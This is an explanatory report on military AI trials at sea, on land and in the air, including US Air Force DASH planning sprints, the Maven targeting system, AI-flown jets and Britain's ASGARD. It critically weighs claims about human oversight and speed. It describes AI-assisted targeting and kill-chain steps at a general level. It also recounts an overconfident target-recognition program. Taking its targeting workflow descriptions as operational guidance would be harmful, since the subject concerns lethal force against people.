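# Military AI experiments at sea, on land and in the air: human oversight and the speed of conflict

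## What is being tested, and what do "oversight" and "tempo" mean?

Armed forces are testing artificial intelligence (AI) at sea, on land and in the air. They use it to sort sensor data, pick out possible targets, draft plans, and steer uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Some of these uses have already reached the battlefield. Much of this work comes with claims that people will stay in charge and that the force will act faster than its enemy.

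In the first claim, "oversight" means a person's real ability to understand, refuse, correct or stop what a system does. Clicking an "approve" button does not prove that the person has this ability. In the second claim, "tempo" means how quickly a force completes its cycle of observing, deciding and acting, compared with its opponent. Oversight can reduce tempo, because an officer who checks a recommendation uses time that the force hoped to save. How much time a system leaves for checking depends on what it does and when in an attack it is used.

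### One target through the kill chain

Planners break an attack into a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, which leaves its shelter, fires and drives off.

In "find", a drone searches an area where commanders expect launchers and films a vehicle. Software can check the footage first. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) gives the example of Project Maven, a US programme that detects and tags objects in imagery so that analysts know where to look. In "fix", staff turn more sensors on the vehicle, confirm that it is a launcher, determine its position and estimate how long it will stay within reach. AI can combine radar, intercepted signals and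 images into a single identification. In "track", staff keep following the launcher. If the sensors lose it under a bridge, staff have to fix it again, and sometimes find it again.

Staff exercise most of their judgement in the step called "target". They choose the effect they want, match an available aircraft and weapon to it, and estimate the harm to civilians. They check the strike against the law of war, the list of places they must not strike and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how a force may use weapons). Then they obtain approval. The Air Force notes that "target" can be the longest of the six steps. AI can help here by recommending a weapon or proposing a course of action (COA), a plan for which forces do what, when and with which weapons. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled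 Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

In "engage", staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to an operator. AI may guide the weapon, finish the attack after a drone has lost its radio link, or make the decision to fire. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the second of these uses as "last mile targeting". In "assess", the last step in the chain, sensors observe the target again, software can help to estimate the damage, and staff decide whether to strike a second time. Wood and colleagues sensibly conclude that a criticism of one such system need not apply to another. For example, a program that flags trucks in video has little in common with a drone that chooses which truck to attack, beyond some shared technology.

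Air Force planners usually work 72 to 96 hours ahead for a fixed target such as a bridge, but they may have only minutes for a target that turns up unplanned. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the times for one such strike. On 7 April 2003, at about 2 p.m., someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a crater. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber got its new task, so in this case at least, faster aircraft would have saved little time. Software that speeds up sifting, checking and matching is aimed at those 48 minutes. But acting within the hour did not make the sighting any more reliable, and American troops captured Saddam alive that December.

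The Air Force wanted a shorter kill chain because its opponents had learned to hide and keep moving. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* describes Serb tanks hidden under trees and Taliban fighters in caves. But according to the service's own doctrine, less time means less coordination, which raises the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians, or of sending an aircraft with the wrong munition. Commanders have to weigh that risk against the harm a launcher may do if it gets away. The doctrine's remedies are mostly conventional, such as setting priorities beforehand, rehearsing, and running steps in parallel.

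### Advice and autonomy

Most of the AI in the walk-through above is decision support. A decision-support system sorts data or recommends actions to a person, who makes the formal decision. Militaries have had such software since the 1970s, when programmers wrote its rules by hand; newer versions learn patterns from data. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. It objects that users cannot determine in advance who or what such a weapon will strike, or exactly when and where (ICRC, 2026).

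Errors lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If the software mistakes a bus for a launcher, an autonomous weapon will attack the bus unless something prevents it. With decision support, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, the bus is in danger only if a person believes the output and acts on it, so in theory that person is a safeguard.

In practice, the safeguard can weaken even when a person still formally makes the decision. A system that ranks targets also determines which ones the officer looks at, and she never gets to consider what it filters out. The way it frames a choice can sway her, as can automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should lead one to reject it. She may also have less time to decide. If the software proposes sixty targets an hour instead of three, she has one minute for each instead of twenty.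 Blanchard and Bruun warn that, at worst, the system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves what it recommends.

Decision support can still be useful. The ICRC, which is wary of these tools, told the United Nations in 2025 that commanders may use them and that well-designed ones may help reduce civilian harm. It added that the law binds people, not the software. A system that maps hospitals and water mains around a target, for example, could improve a hurried estimate. In their own submission to the UN, Dorsey, Bo and colleagues worry that the long-running Geneva talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons, while decision support is spreading through targeting and shaping how people exercise judgement there.

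### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. If no one has either role, the human is out of the loop.

The American Patriot air-defence missile can illustrate both "in the loop" and "on the loop". In manual mode, the system detects and selects targets, but the operator decides whether to engage each one and is therefore in the loop. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without waiting for the operator, and a crew that watches and can break off the engagement is on the loop. A buried landmine is the clearest example of a human out of the loop, since nobody approves the explosion or can stop it when someone steps on the mine. The Patriot also shows why it is hard to sort hardware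 into "autonomous" and "not autonomous", since the same battery can change category when its crew changes the mode.

Some strategists want to exploit that flexibility. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that human authority should shift as a fight develops, with people in the loop where legal clarity and control of escalation matter most, and on the loop where the machine's pace matters more. She adds a third position, "near the loop", in which people shape the machine's thresholds and aims. The scheme is attractive, but it depends on people noticing in time when to move back into the loop. A veto also works only if the supervisor has time to see the mistake, understand it and act before the missile launches, and a supervisor can be "on the loop" without having that time.

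### Boyd's loop and the case for tempo

The best-known model of combat decisions is also a loop, which US Air Force colonel John Boyd called OODA (observe, orient, decide, act). According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was speaking of "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s.

Operating inside an opponent's loop means finishing one's own cycle before the opponent finishes theirs. If one side needs ten minutes per cycle and the other thirty, the slower side's orders respond to a situation that the faster side has since changed three times. Advocates of tempo expect this advantage in addition to the simpler one of hitting a launcher before it drives away or a missile before it lands. Annett argues that because machines can fuse data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace faster than unaided people can, the advantage passes to whoever acts coherently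 at computer speed. She also observes that faster commitment reduces the opportunities for political intervention, which a general may welcome but a government trying to keep a border clash from becoming a war would not.

Popular versions of OODA focus only on speed, and Boyd was still describing a straight sequence of four steps in 1989. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes his June 1995 sketch as having orientation at its centre, with a direct line from orientation to action. Orientation means making sense of what one sees, and it is shaped by culture, previous experience and new information. A practised pilot can act quickly, without a deliberate choice, because he already understands the situation. If a force has misread the situation, going through the loop faster only leads it to the wrong action sooner.

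Wood and colleagues say that decision support contributes mainly to the observe and orient steps, and also ranks options for the decide step. Annett says that orientation becomes "increasingly machine-mediated". The person who still makes the decision may then rely on an understanding of the situation that she had little part in forming.

### What a trial can prove

Claims about oversight and tempo rest on very different kinds of trials. In *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, a 2008 article for military testers, Kass sets out four requirements for a valid experiment. Participants must be able to use the new capability, and experimenters must be able to detect a change, isolate its cause, and relate the result to real operations. In his example, operators use old sensors on the first day of an exercise and new ones on the second. If they spot more targets on the second day, the cause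 could be the new sensors or the practice they gained on the first day.

No single experiment can fully meet all four demands, because they conflict. Tight control helps isolate a cause but makes the setting less like war, and a free-running exercise does the reverse. Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new equipment was not ready.

| Kind of trial | What it can show | What it leaves open |
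|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study: people make simulated decisions while researchers vary one condition | Whether time pressure or a machine's advice changes their choices | How they would choose when tired, afraid and answerable for real deaths |
| Software sprint: developers and officers try a tool on set problems for a few days | Whether the tool runs, how fast it produces options, what faults experts find in them | Whether the plans would survive bad data and a thinking enemy |
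| Field exercise: units use prototypes with real vehicles and radios | Whether crews, machines and networks work together outdoors | What caused a good result, since units seldom repeat the trial |
| Live-fire test: a weapon engages a target on a range | Whether the chain works through to a hit | Whether the system can tell targets from civilians in places nobody has prepared |
| Wartime use | Whether the system works against a real enemy | What would have happened without it, and often how many errors it made |

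Kass's "human-in-the-loop experiment" is a simulation in which a real staff makes the decisions. The term is easy to misread because it does not refer to who approves strikes.

Autonomy makes each kind of trial harder to interpret. With no operator in continuous control, the machine has to run its own OODA loop across many environments and missions, and the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) concedes in its testing guidebook that the requirements for such behaviour are often vague or untestable. Sponsors may also have goals other than measurement. Nurkin and Siegel recommend repeated real-world experiments partly because these build operators' trust in the machines and speed up adoption, though they also want operators to learn where the machines break. An experiment can build trust without showing that the trust is deserved. Timing a trial also doesn't measure oversight. To do that, experimenters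 would have to mix wrong recommendations with right ones and count how many of the wrong ones people catch.

### Why sea, land and air differ

Results from one domain do not transfer directly to another. Blanchard and Bruun name the conditions that matter: how far the surroundings are known in advance, observable, cluttered and changing, and whether civilians are present. Land is usually the hardest domain on most of these counts. Buildings and trees hide things, civilians live among the targets, and hills and walls block radio. The open sea is emptier, though fishing boats and merchant ships cross it, and ships far apart need satellites or relays to communicate. Even so, a missile that skims the waves at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 27 kilometres away leaves a ship's crew about 90 seconds to respond. The air has even less clutter, apart from airliners, but threats approach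 fastest there. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, close a gap of 60 kilometres in 100 seconds. Jamming may also cut them off from their commanders, which is why the Mitchell Institute (2023), an American airpower think tank, urged the Air Force to buy more F-35 and B-21 aircraft that can complete a kill chain on their own. Those aircraft have a pilot on board who can make the decision, whereas an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link has no human to make it.

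## What have experiments in the air shown?

Much of what the US Air Force has published about AI and speed comes from simulations in Las Vegas rather than flights. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which tests command software, runs the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) there. In each two-week sprint, programmers write planning tools and air battle managers use them in simulated combat. Air battle managers direct aircraft during a fight, from a control centre or a radar plane. The squadron keeps the sprints unclassified so that companies can take part without long security checks. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and the early sprints each covered one.

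### DASH 1: what to do about a target

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with a decision that the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity". When an enemy unit appears, or a friendly one needs supplies, battle managers have to work out which actions are possible, which the rules permit and which are worth taking. The official account is Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Four companies and a team of the squadron's own programmers wrote the software. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then similar ones with the new software.

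Average decision time fell to one-seventh with the software, according to Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the programme. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error".

Those are large gains, but practice could explain part of them. The battle managers worked first without the software and then with it, which is the same weakness as in Kass's sensor example. A second group that did the runs in reverse order would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the software. The scenarios also differed, so the later ones may have been easier. Cannon called the analysis initial.

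Most of the extra solutions came from getting through more problems, since three times as many solutions to more than twice as many problems is less than one and a half times as many per problem. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reported that the Air Force presented this as more decisions with no loss of quality. But if "on par" means that people and software got the same share of answers wrong, three times as many right answers came with about three times as many wrong ones. A staff that acted on all of them would make more mistakes per hour than before.

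### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

In July and August 2025 the squadron moved on to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that one answer may combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence plane and a data link. The simulated force also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools. Another participant, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems.

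Six companies and one military team watched crews do the job without software, then built tools and tested them with the crews in 45-minute simulations. When a task arrived, a tool listed the available weapon systems in order of preference, often with reasons for the ranking. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced thirty times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem.

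The department described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It said that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, though this is an estimate rather than the result of a second run. In a list of 300 recommendations, that change would reduce the number of invalid ones from about 90 to fewer than 30. Nobody would read all 300, because the software ranks them, so the error rate among the first few matters more than the overall rate. The department gave only the overall rate and did not say how long people would need to check the output.

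Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the sprints, was more guarded when he spoke to reporters that September. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes him as saying that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target's heat. Mohan likewise told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better. He still wanted a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

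Claude's remarks and the official "on par" can both be true, because software that matches human accuracy will still produce many unusable plans if people do too. The department published no human error rate for DASH 2, so "on par" may mean that both performed well or that both performed poorly. The software and people do make different kinds of mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) described the software's errors as subtle, and pointed out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than absurd ones. For example, a plan that assigns an infrared missile to a target under cloud looks sound unless the reviewer considers the weather.

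The claim that AI planned "400 times faster" comes from the same article and is a journalist's arithmetic, not an Air Force measurement. Claude had said that the software produced ten plans in about 8 seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes. The people therefore took 320 seconds per plan, and in that time the software could produce 400 if it kept up its pace of 1.25 per second. This calculation counts the plan to use an infrared missile under cloud the same as any other, and it includes plans that a commander may have no use for. Measured by how long the commander waits for a set of plans, the software was about 120 times faster (960 seconds divided by 8).

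Col. John Ohlund, by then the programme's director, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure, saying the software made recommendations sixteen times faster than people. If it took less than ten seconds, people would have taken less than three minutes. But Claude said people took 16 minutes, and an airman who took part said the whole process took about ten. The officials were evidently timing different parts of the work, and none of them explained which.

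### DASH 3: whole plans, and a score of 97%

In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and AI tools had to produce complete courses of action. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that can approach from several directions, each with its own risks and its own needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences. Six companies and a military team again supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools could produce options in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid.

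The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for people in general. The top score among seven teams will be higher than the average, so a fairer comparison would be between the average tool and the average crew, or the best tool and the best crew, but Henley gave no scores for the other tools. One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point. The Air Force also graded the plans itself, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

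Ohlund acknowledged other differences in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with the commander's aims and spreadsheets of weapon statistics. The company with the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The human participants had to remember it all under deliberate time pressure, and often couldn't. The organisers also gave them problems outside their normal training, such as how to investigate a strange radio signal or protect a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

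DASH 3 tested people under more realistic conditions than it tested software. A real war would also exhaust staffs and give them unfamiliar problems. But it would give the software late, contradictory and badly formatted data, whereas the winning team in DASH 3 had tidied the data beforehand.

The simulation could not fully include weather either, so organisers manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. In Claude's example from DASH 2, the software had failed to account for weather, and a 97% score in DASH 3 doesn't show that the developers fixed that fault. Ohlund also said that his team saw no "hallucinations", the invented or irrelevant answers that language models sometimes give. That is encouraging, but proposing an infrared missile under cloud wouldn't count as a hallucination, because the missile exists and the software has only overlooked a reason not to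 use it.

Even with these reservations, the human score is a serious argument for the tools. If hurried officers get half their plans wrong on problems they may well face in a war, leaving the work to them is not safe. But officers who are unfamiliar with a problem also find it harder to supervise the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported that Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, wants to start with narrow uses in which operators already know roughly what a good answer looks like and can second-guess the machine. An airman who has never worked with electronic warfare can't do that for a jamming plan.

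Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that units can carry out.

### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the squadron joined the three decisions from the earlier sprints into one sequence, in an event called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* explains that one tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapon systems for doing it, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Different companies supplied the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Getting rival products to work together was a technical achievement, but linking tools in a sequence also passes errors from one to the next. If each of three tools were right 90% of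 the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

The only speed figure Henley reported came from a participant, Capt. Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six in that time. The team had practiced for a week by then, so practice may explain some of the gain, as in DASH 1. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant acceleration. He gave no accuracy figures.

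The latest sprint took place in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading the crew. The Air Force's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, 2026), appeared on 8 September. It gives no figures for speed or accuracy, although its first sentence claims that human-machine teaming can "significantly accelerate the joint kill chain". The measurements seem to exist, because a laboratory official describes software that assessed the runs with and without the companies' tools and showed the results to vendors and operators at once. The scenarios had also become more demanding, with rules of engagement that changed during the fight. That would be a good test of whether a tool keeps to its orders, which makes the lack of accuracy figures more regrettable.

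The speed figures from the series count quite different things:

| Event | Published or implied gain in speed | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | 7 times | Average decision time of people with the software and without it |
| DASH 2, July–August 2025 | 16 times | Time to a recommendation, in Ohlund's figure |
| DASH 2, from Claude's numbers | 120 times | Wait for a set of plans: 8 seconds against 16 minutes |
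| DASH 2, from the same numbers | 400 times | Plans per second, including unusable ones |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | More than 19 times | Under a minute for the software, about 19 minutes for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | 5 or 6 times | Tasks that one team finished in about an hour, in a captain's estimate |
| DASH, July 2026 | None published | |

The gains are smallest in DASH 1 and MASH, where the measured time includes the work of the people who use the software. Those figures are the best guide to tempo, because a force has not completed its cycle until somebody decides and the order goes out. A staff that works five to seven times faster would have a considerable advantage over an opponent who plans by hand, but not a 400-fold one.

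No published count from any sprint shows how many of the software's bad recommendations the battle managers noticed and refused. The data for DASH 2 and DASH 3 only compare the software with people or count what the software produced.

### Comparing recommendations side by side

The 805th squadron came closer to that question in Experiment 3, in June 2025, between the first two sprints. Defense News' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) described a four-day exercise in a simulated battle space, although the official dates run from 4 to 13 June. Its central tool was an application within the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-based software for finding targets and passing them to units that can strike. The application recommended how to deal with unplanned targets. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*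 that operators worked out their own courses of action without relying on the application, and observers compared these with its recommendations.

This design has an advantage over DASH 1's because people and software work on the same problem, so an easier scenario or a second day's practice cannot explain the difference between their answers. The operators also decided on their own, so the software could not influence them. The lead planner, Capt. Abby Brown, said that her team cared more about the accuracy of recommendations than their number. Henley gave no accuracy figures, however, and said only that the differences brought out human strengths such as intuition and experience.

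A larger event, Capstone 2025, closed the squadron's series for that year. Operators faced the same scenario and targets each day for five days, while the organisers made the surroundings more complex. Henley reported in *Capstone 2025* that the operators early on noticed discrepancies in the recommendations of a targeting tool called Maverick. They changed its priorities, and its recommendations became more accurate. This was full human oversight, because people found faults and corrected them, but they did so over several days and on targets they came to know well. The improvement may not carry over to new targets, and Henley did not report how many faults the operators missed.

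### A confident mistake about missiles

Planning tools like these start from a target that a person or other software has already identified, so following even a flawless plan will destroy the wrong thing if that identification is wrong.

In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described how an experimental target-recognition program failed (originally reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program performed well on data from a sensor that searched at an angle for one surface-to-surface missile. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

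In this test, about 75 of every hundred identifications were wrong. If the program's 90% confidence had been accurate, only about ten would have been. An operator who used the score to decide which identifications to double-check would have accepted most of the errors. An equally inaccurate program that reported low confidence would have been far less dangerous, because its scores would have prompted the operator to look again.

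Engineers call such software "brittle", meaning it can't cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, traced the problem to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Driverless car companies can film more pedestrians, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, so developers increasingly use artificial images. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

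He was giving rough figures for one experimental program almost five years ago, so the 25% doesn't show how well current systems recognise targets. But the cause remains, since an enemy who has learned to hide launchers will try to make them look unlike anything in the training data. Neither a test on familiar images nor a planning sprint in which the organisers supply the target can show how the software will respond to that.

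### AI at the controls

The Air Force has let AI fly as well as plan, at first with people on board. Its main test aircraft is the X-62A, a modified F-16 with an autonomous pilot system. In September 2023 the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot, in a joint test with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. People sat in the X-62A throughout and could take control if necessary. According to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024), the military called the test a success but did not disclose who had won. The public results therefore show that software could handle a jet in close manoeuvres with another one, but not whether it fights better than a pilot.

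Fortune (2024) reported in May that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had ridden in the front seat for a later AI-flown dogfight. By then the service planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. According to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026), Lockheed's research arm acknowledged in February 2026 that test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile. Evasion is a sensible use to try early because a pilot may have only seconds to react and a wrong turn endangers only the crew.

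A pilot in the cockpit can see and feel what the software is doing and can switch it off. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests some years ago, a pilot who feared for his or her safety turned off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight. The report does not establish whether the software was about to do something dangerous or would have flown well. Either way, the pilot had real control, including the power to misjudge the software and switch it off.

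The Air Force selected Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A as prototypes of its new uncrewed aircraft, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Testers prepared the YFQ-44A for its first missile shot in stages. In February 2026 the Air Force announced flights with an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use against aircraft beyond visual range, to check airworthiness and the loads on the structure (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force Begins AIM-120 Beyond Visual Range Missile Integration*, 2026). Next, testers checked the data link between aircraft and missile and confirmed, in simulation, that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The YFQ-44A then fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, as The Aviationist reported on 15 July (*YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026).

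A human operator authorised the missile release. The Air Force stressed that the aircraft may not use weapons on its own initiative, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time*. Once the operator gives permission, the aircraft carries out the engagement by itself, within limits the operator has set.

The aircraft fired a real missile at what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* calls "a digital target", a simulated aircraft in secluded airspace. The shot could therefore show that the link, the command and the launch worked together, but not that the missile would have hit an enemy jet. The aircraft also did not have to find the target. According to Anduril, quoted in The War Zone's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), the company's software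 received a target track, and an operator then told the aircraft to engage.

The operator's approval was only as reliable as the information behind it, which in the Mojave test was one track that everyone involved knew was simulated. In combat, an operator beyond line of sight can't look out of a cockpit window to check whether a track is an enemy fighter or an airliner. If software identified the track, the operator needs other evidence to catch an error like the one Simpson described, and enough time to examine it before the missile is launched.

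## What have experiments on land shown?

The Maven Smart System, which the Air Force used in Experiment 3, was developed in Army exercises in North Carolina. The 18th Airborne Corps, whose troops deploy at short notice to crises abroad, has run these exercises since 2020 under the name Scarlet Dragon.

### How soldiers and companies built Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 under Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer at the Pentagon. Its first partner in the Army was an intelligence brigade, but Cukor wanted to connect the people who study images with those who fire weapons. He found an ally in Col. Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman at the corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces what followed.

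The software gathers images and other sensor data, including satellite data, and highlights possible targets for an analyst to check. It then sends the strike request to an officer who can approve it, then to a firing unit, and finally back to analysts who assess the damage. Without the software, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data and did these steps by hand.

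The corps developed the system in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle instead of a fixed specification, and companies wrote or adapted software to meet them. Soldiers tried the result in an exercise, and the developers used their complaints to improve the next version. The exercises began with basic simulations and progressed to units firing live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part, and managers sometimes gave two of them the same task to see whose approach worked better. Company engineers sat beside soldiers and marines, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. Some engineers later went abroad with the corps.

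Working side by side also helped soldiers and developers deal with faults. Early on, one soldier said of the software, "This s--- don't work". Later, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was losing accuracy as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This was real oversight, though a decline across many images is easier to notice than one wrong target in an otherwise good list.

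### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result of the series is Probasco's report that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

Some of that saving is surely real, because software that highlights vehicles in satellite images spares analysts from searching miles of empty ground. But the corps also gained direct access to satellite data and replaced manual steps with a shared digital process, which would have reduced the staff even if people still examined every image. The comparison can't separate these causes. It also compares exercises with a war in which the enemy moved and hid. Probasco did not define "performance", so the corps may have matched the older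 cell in targets per day, minutes per target or something else.

Army leaders now hope that firing units can use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. This goal includes decisions to dismiss a target, which is sensible because it is useful to rule out a school bus quickly. Probasco did not explain how the Army would tell a high-quality decision from a poor one.

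She studied how the corps built the system. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise, and the corps supplied data and access. She wrote that the details of Maven and its use were "not our focus", and that it would be wrong to publish them while the military was using it. The study therefore gives no error rates or count of wrongful strikes, and it doesn't show whether 20 people with Maven pick the wrong target more or less often than 2,000 people without it.

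Some of the missing figures probably exist, since the programme hired the company MORSE to test the software continuously. Gen. Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether developers had finished a planned feature. This left the developers free to change direction, but it also gave them less reason to look for mistakes that did not slow anyone down, unless Kurilla counted accuracy as part of efficiency.

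### Scarlet Dragon in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the corps was holding three exercises a year. The U.S. Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* describes one of them, Scarlet Dragon 26-1. Artillery crews practised loading a truck-mounted rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft, driving it off, carrying out a fire mission and leaving again. Maven sent them target data during the drill, so a crew could have its target soon after the truck left the ramp. Other units pooled tracks from radars, Apache helicopters and air-defence vehicles to warn troops of drones sooner. An experimental uncrewed aircraft released smaller drones from its wings.

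The department published no times or scores. Sean Benson, a warrant officer who works with imagery at the corps, said he liked the series because it had no "defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom suits people who want to find out whether an idea works at all, but it is a poor basis for measurement, because almost any result can pass as a success unless the organisers define success beforehand.

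Biesecker's *Scarlet Dragon 26.3* reported that the exercise of 8 to 17 September 2026 concentrated on sensors that detect drones, including swarms. The case for automation is stronger against drones than in most targeting, because a swarm leaves little time to respond and shooting down a drone usually endangers few people. The corps plans two events for 2027 that will also cover ballistic missiles and strikes on an enemy's weapons before they launch. Officers would have to judge what the enemy is about to do before ordering such a strike, and correctly identifying a launcher with a sensor isn't enough to establish that.

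### ASGARD in Estonia

The British Army has moved quickly with a similar network called ASGARD, which went from discussions in July 2024 to contracts in January 2025 and a first exercise that May (Army Technology, 2025). ASGARD is part of a "digital targeting web" that the government wants to complete across the armed forces by 2027, with more than £1 billion in funding.

*British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan, 2025) lists Asgard's steps in order as sense, identify, weapon, decide and effect. A drone, radar or soldier detects something, then AI identifies and ranks the targets and suggests a weapon for each. A person decides only after that, at the fourth step, and the weapon then strikes. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), which cites a write-up of the exercise, software from Helsing identified the targets.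 A separate program handled legal review and estimates of collateral damage.

The exercise was Hedgehog, in which NATO troops rehearsed defending Estonia against a Russian attack. More than 3,000 British soldiers took part, and French and Estonian forces also used ASGARD. In the British Army's announcement that July, its head, General Sir Roly Walker, said, "What took hours, now takes minutes." Another senior officer told reporters that "hours or even days" had become "seconds or minutes". Walker had earlier claimed that the brigade in Estonia could act ten times faster and ten times further than a year before.

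These statements could describe very different gains. Cutting two hours to twelve minutes would be a tenfold gain, while cutting two days to twenty seconds would be a gain of more than 8,000 times. Neither officer gave the number of targets, the measured times or the procedure that ASGARD replaced. Maj. Gen. Indrek Sirel, who commands the Estonian Division, also praised the system. His view carries some weight because he used ASGARD with his own troops, but he gave it in a testimonial video that the British showed at the launch. The Army also says that ASGARD doubles its "lethality", but part of that must come from the weapons, which include a drone that can hit targets three times as far away as Britain's existing land-based rockets can.

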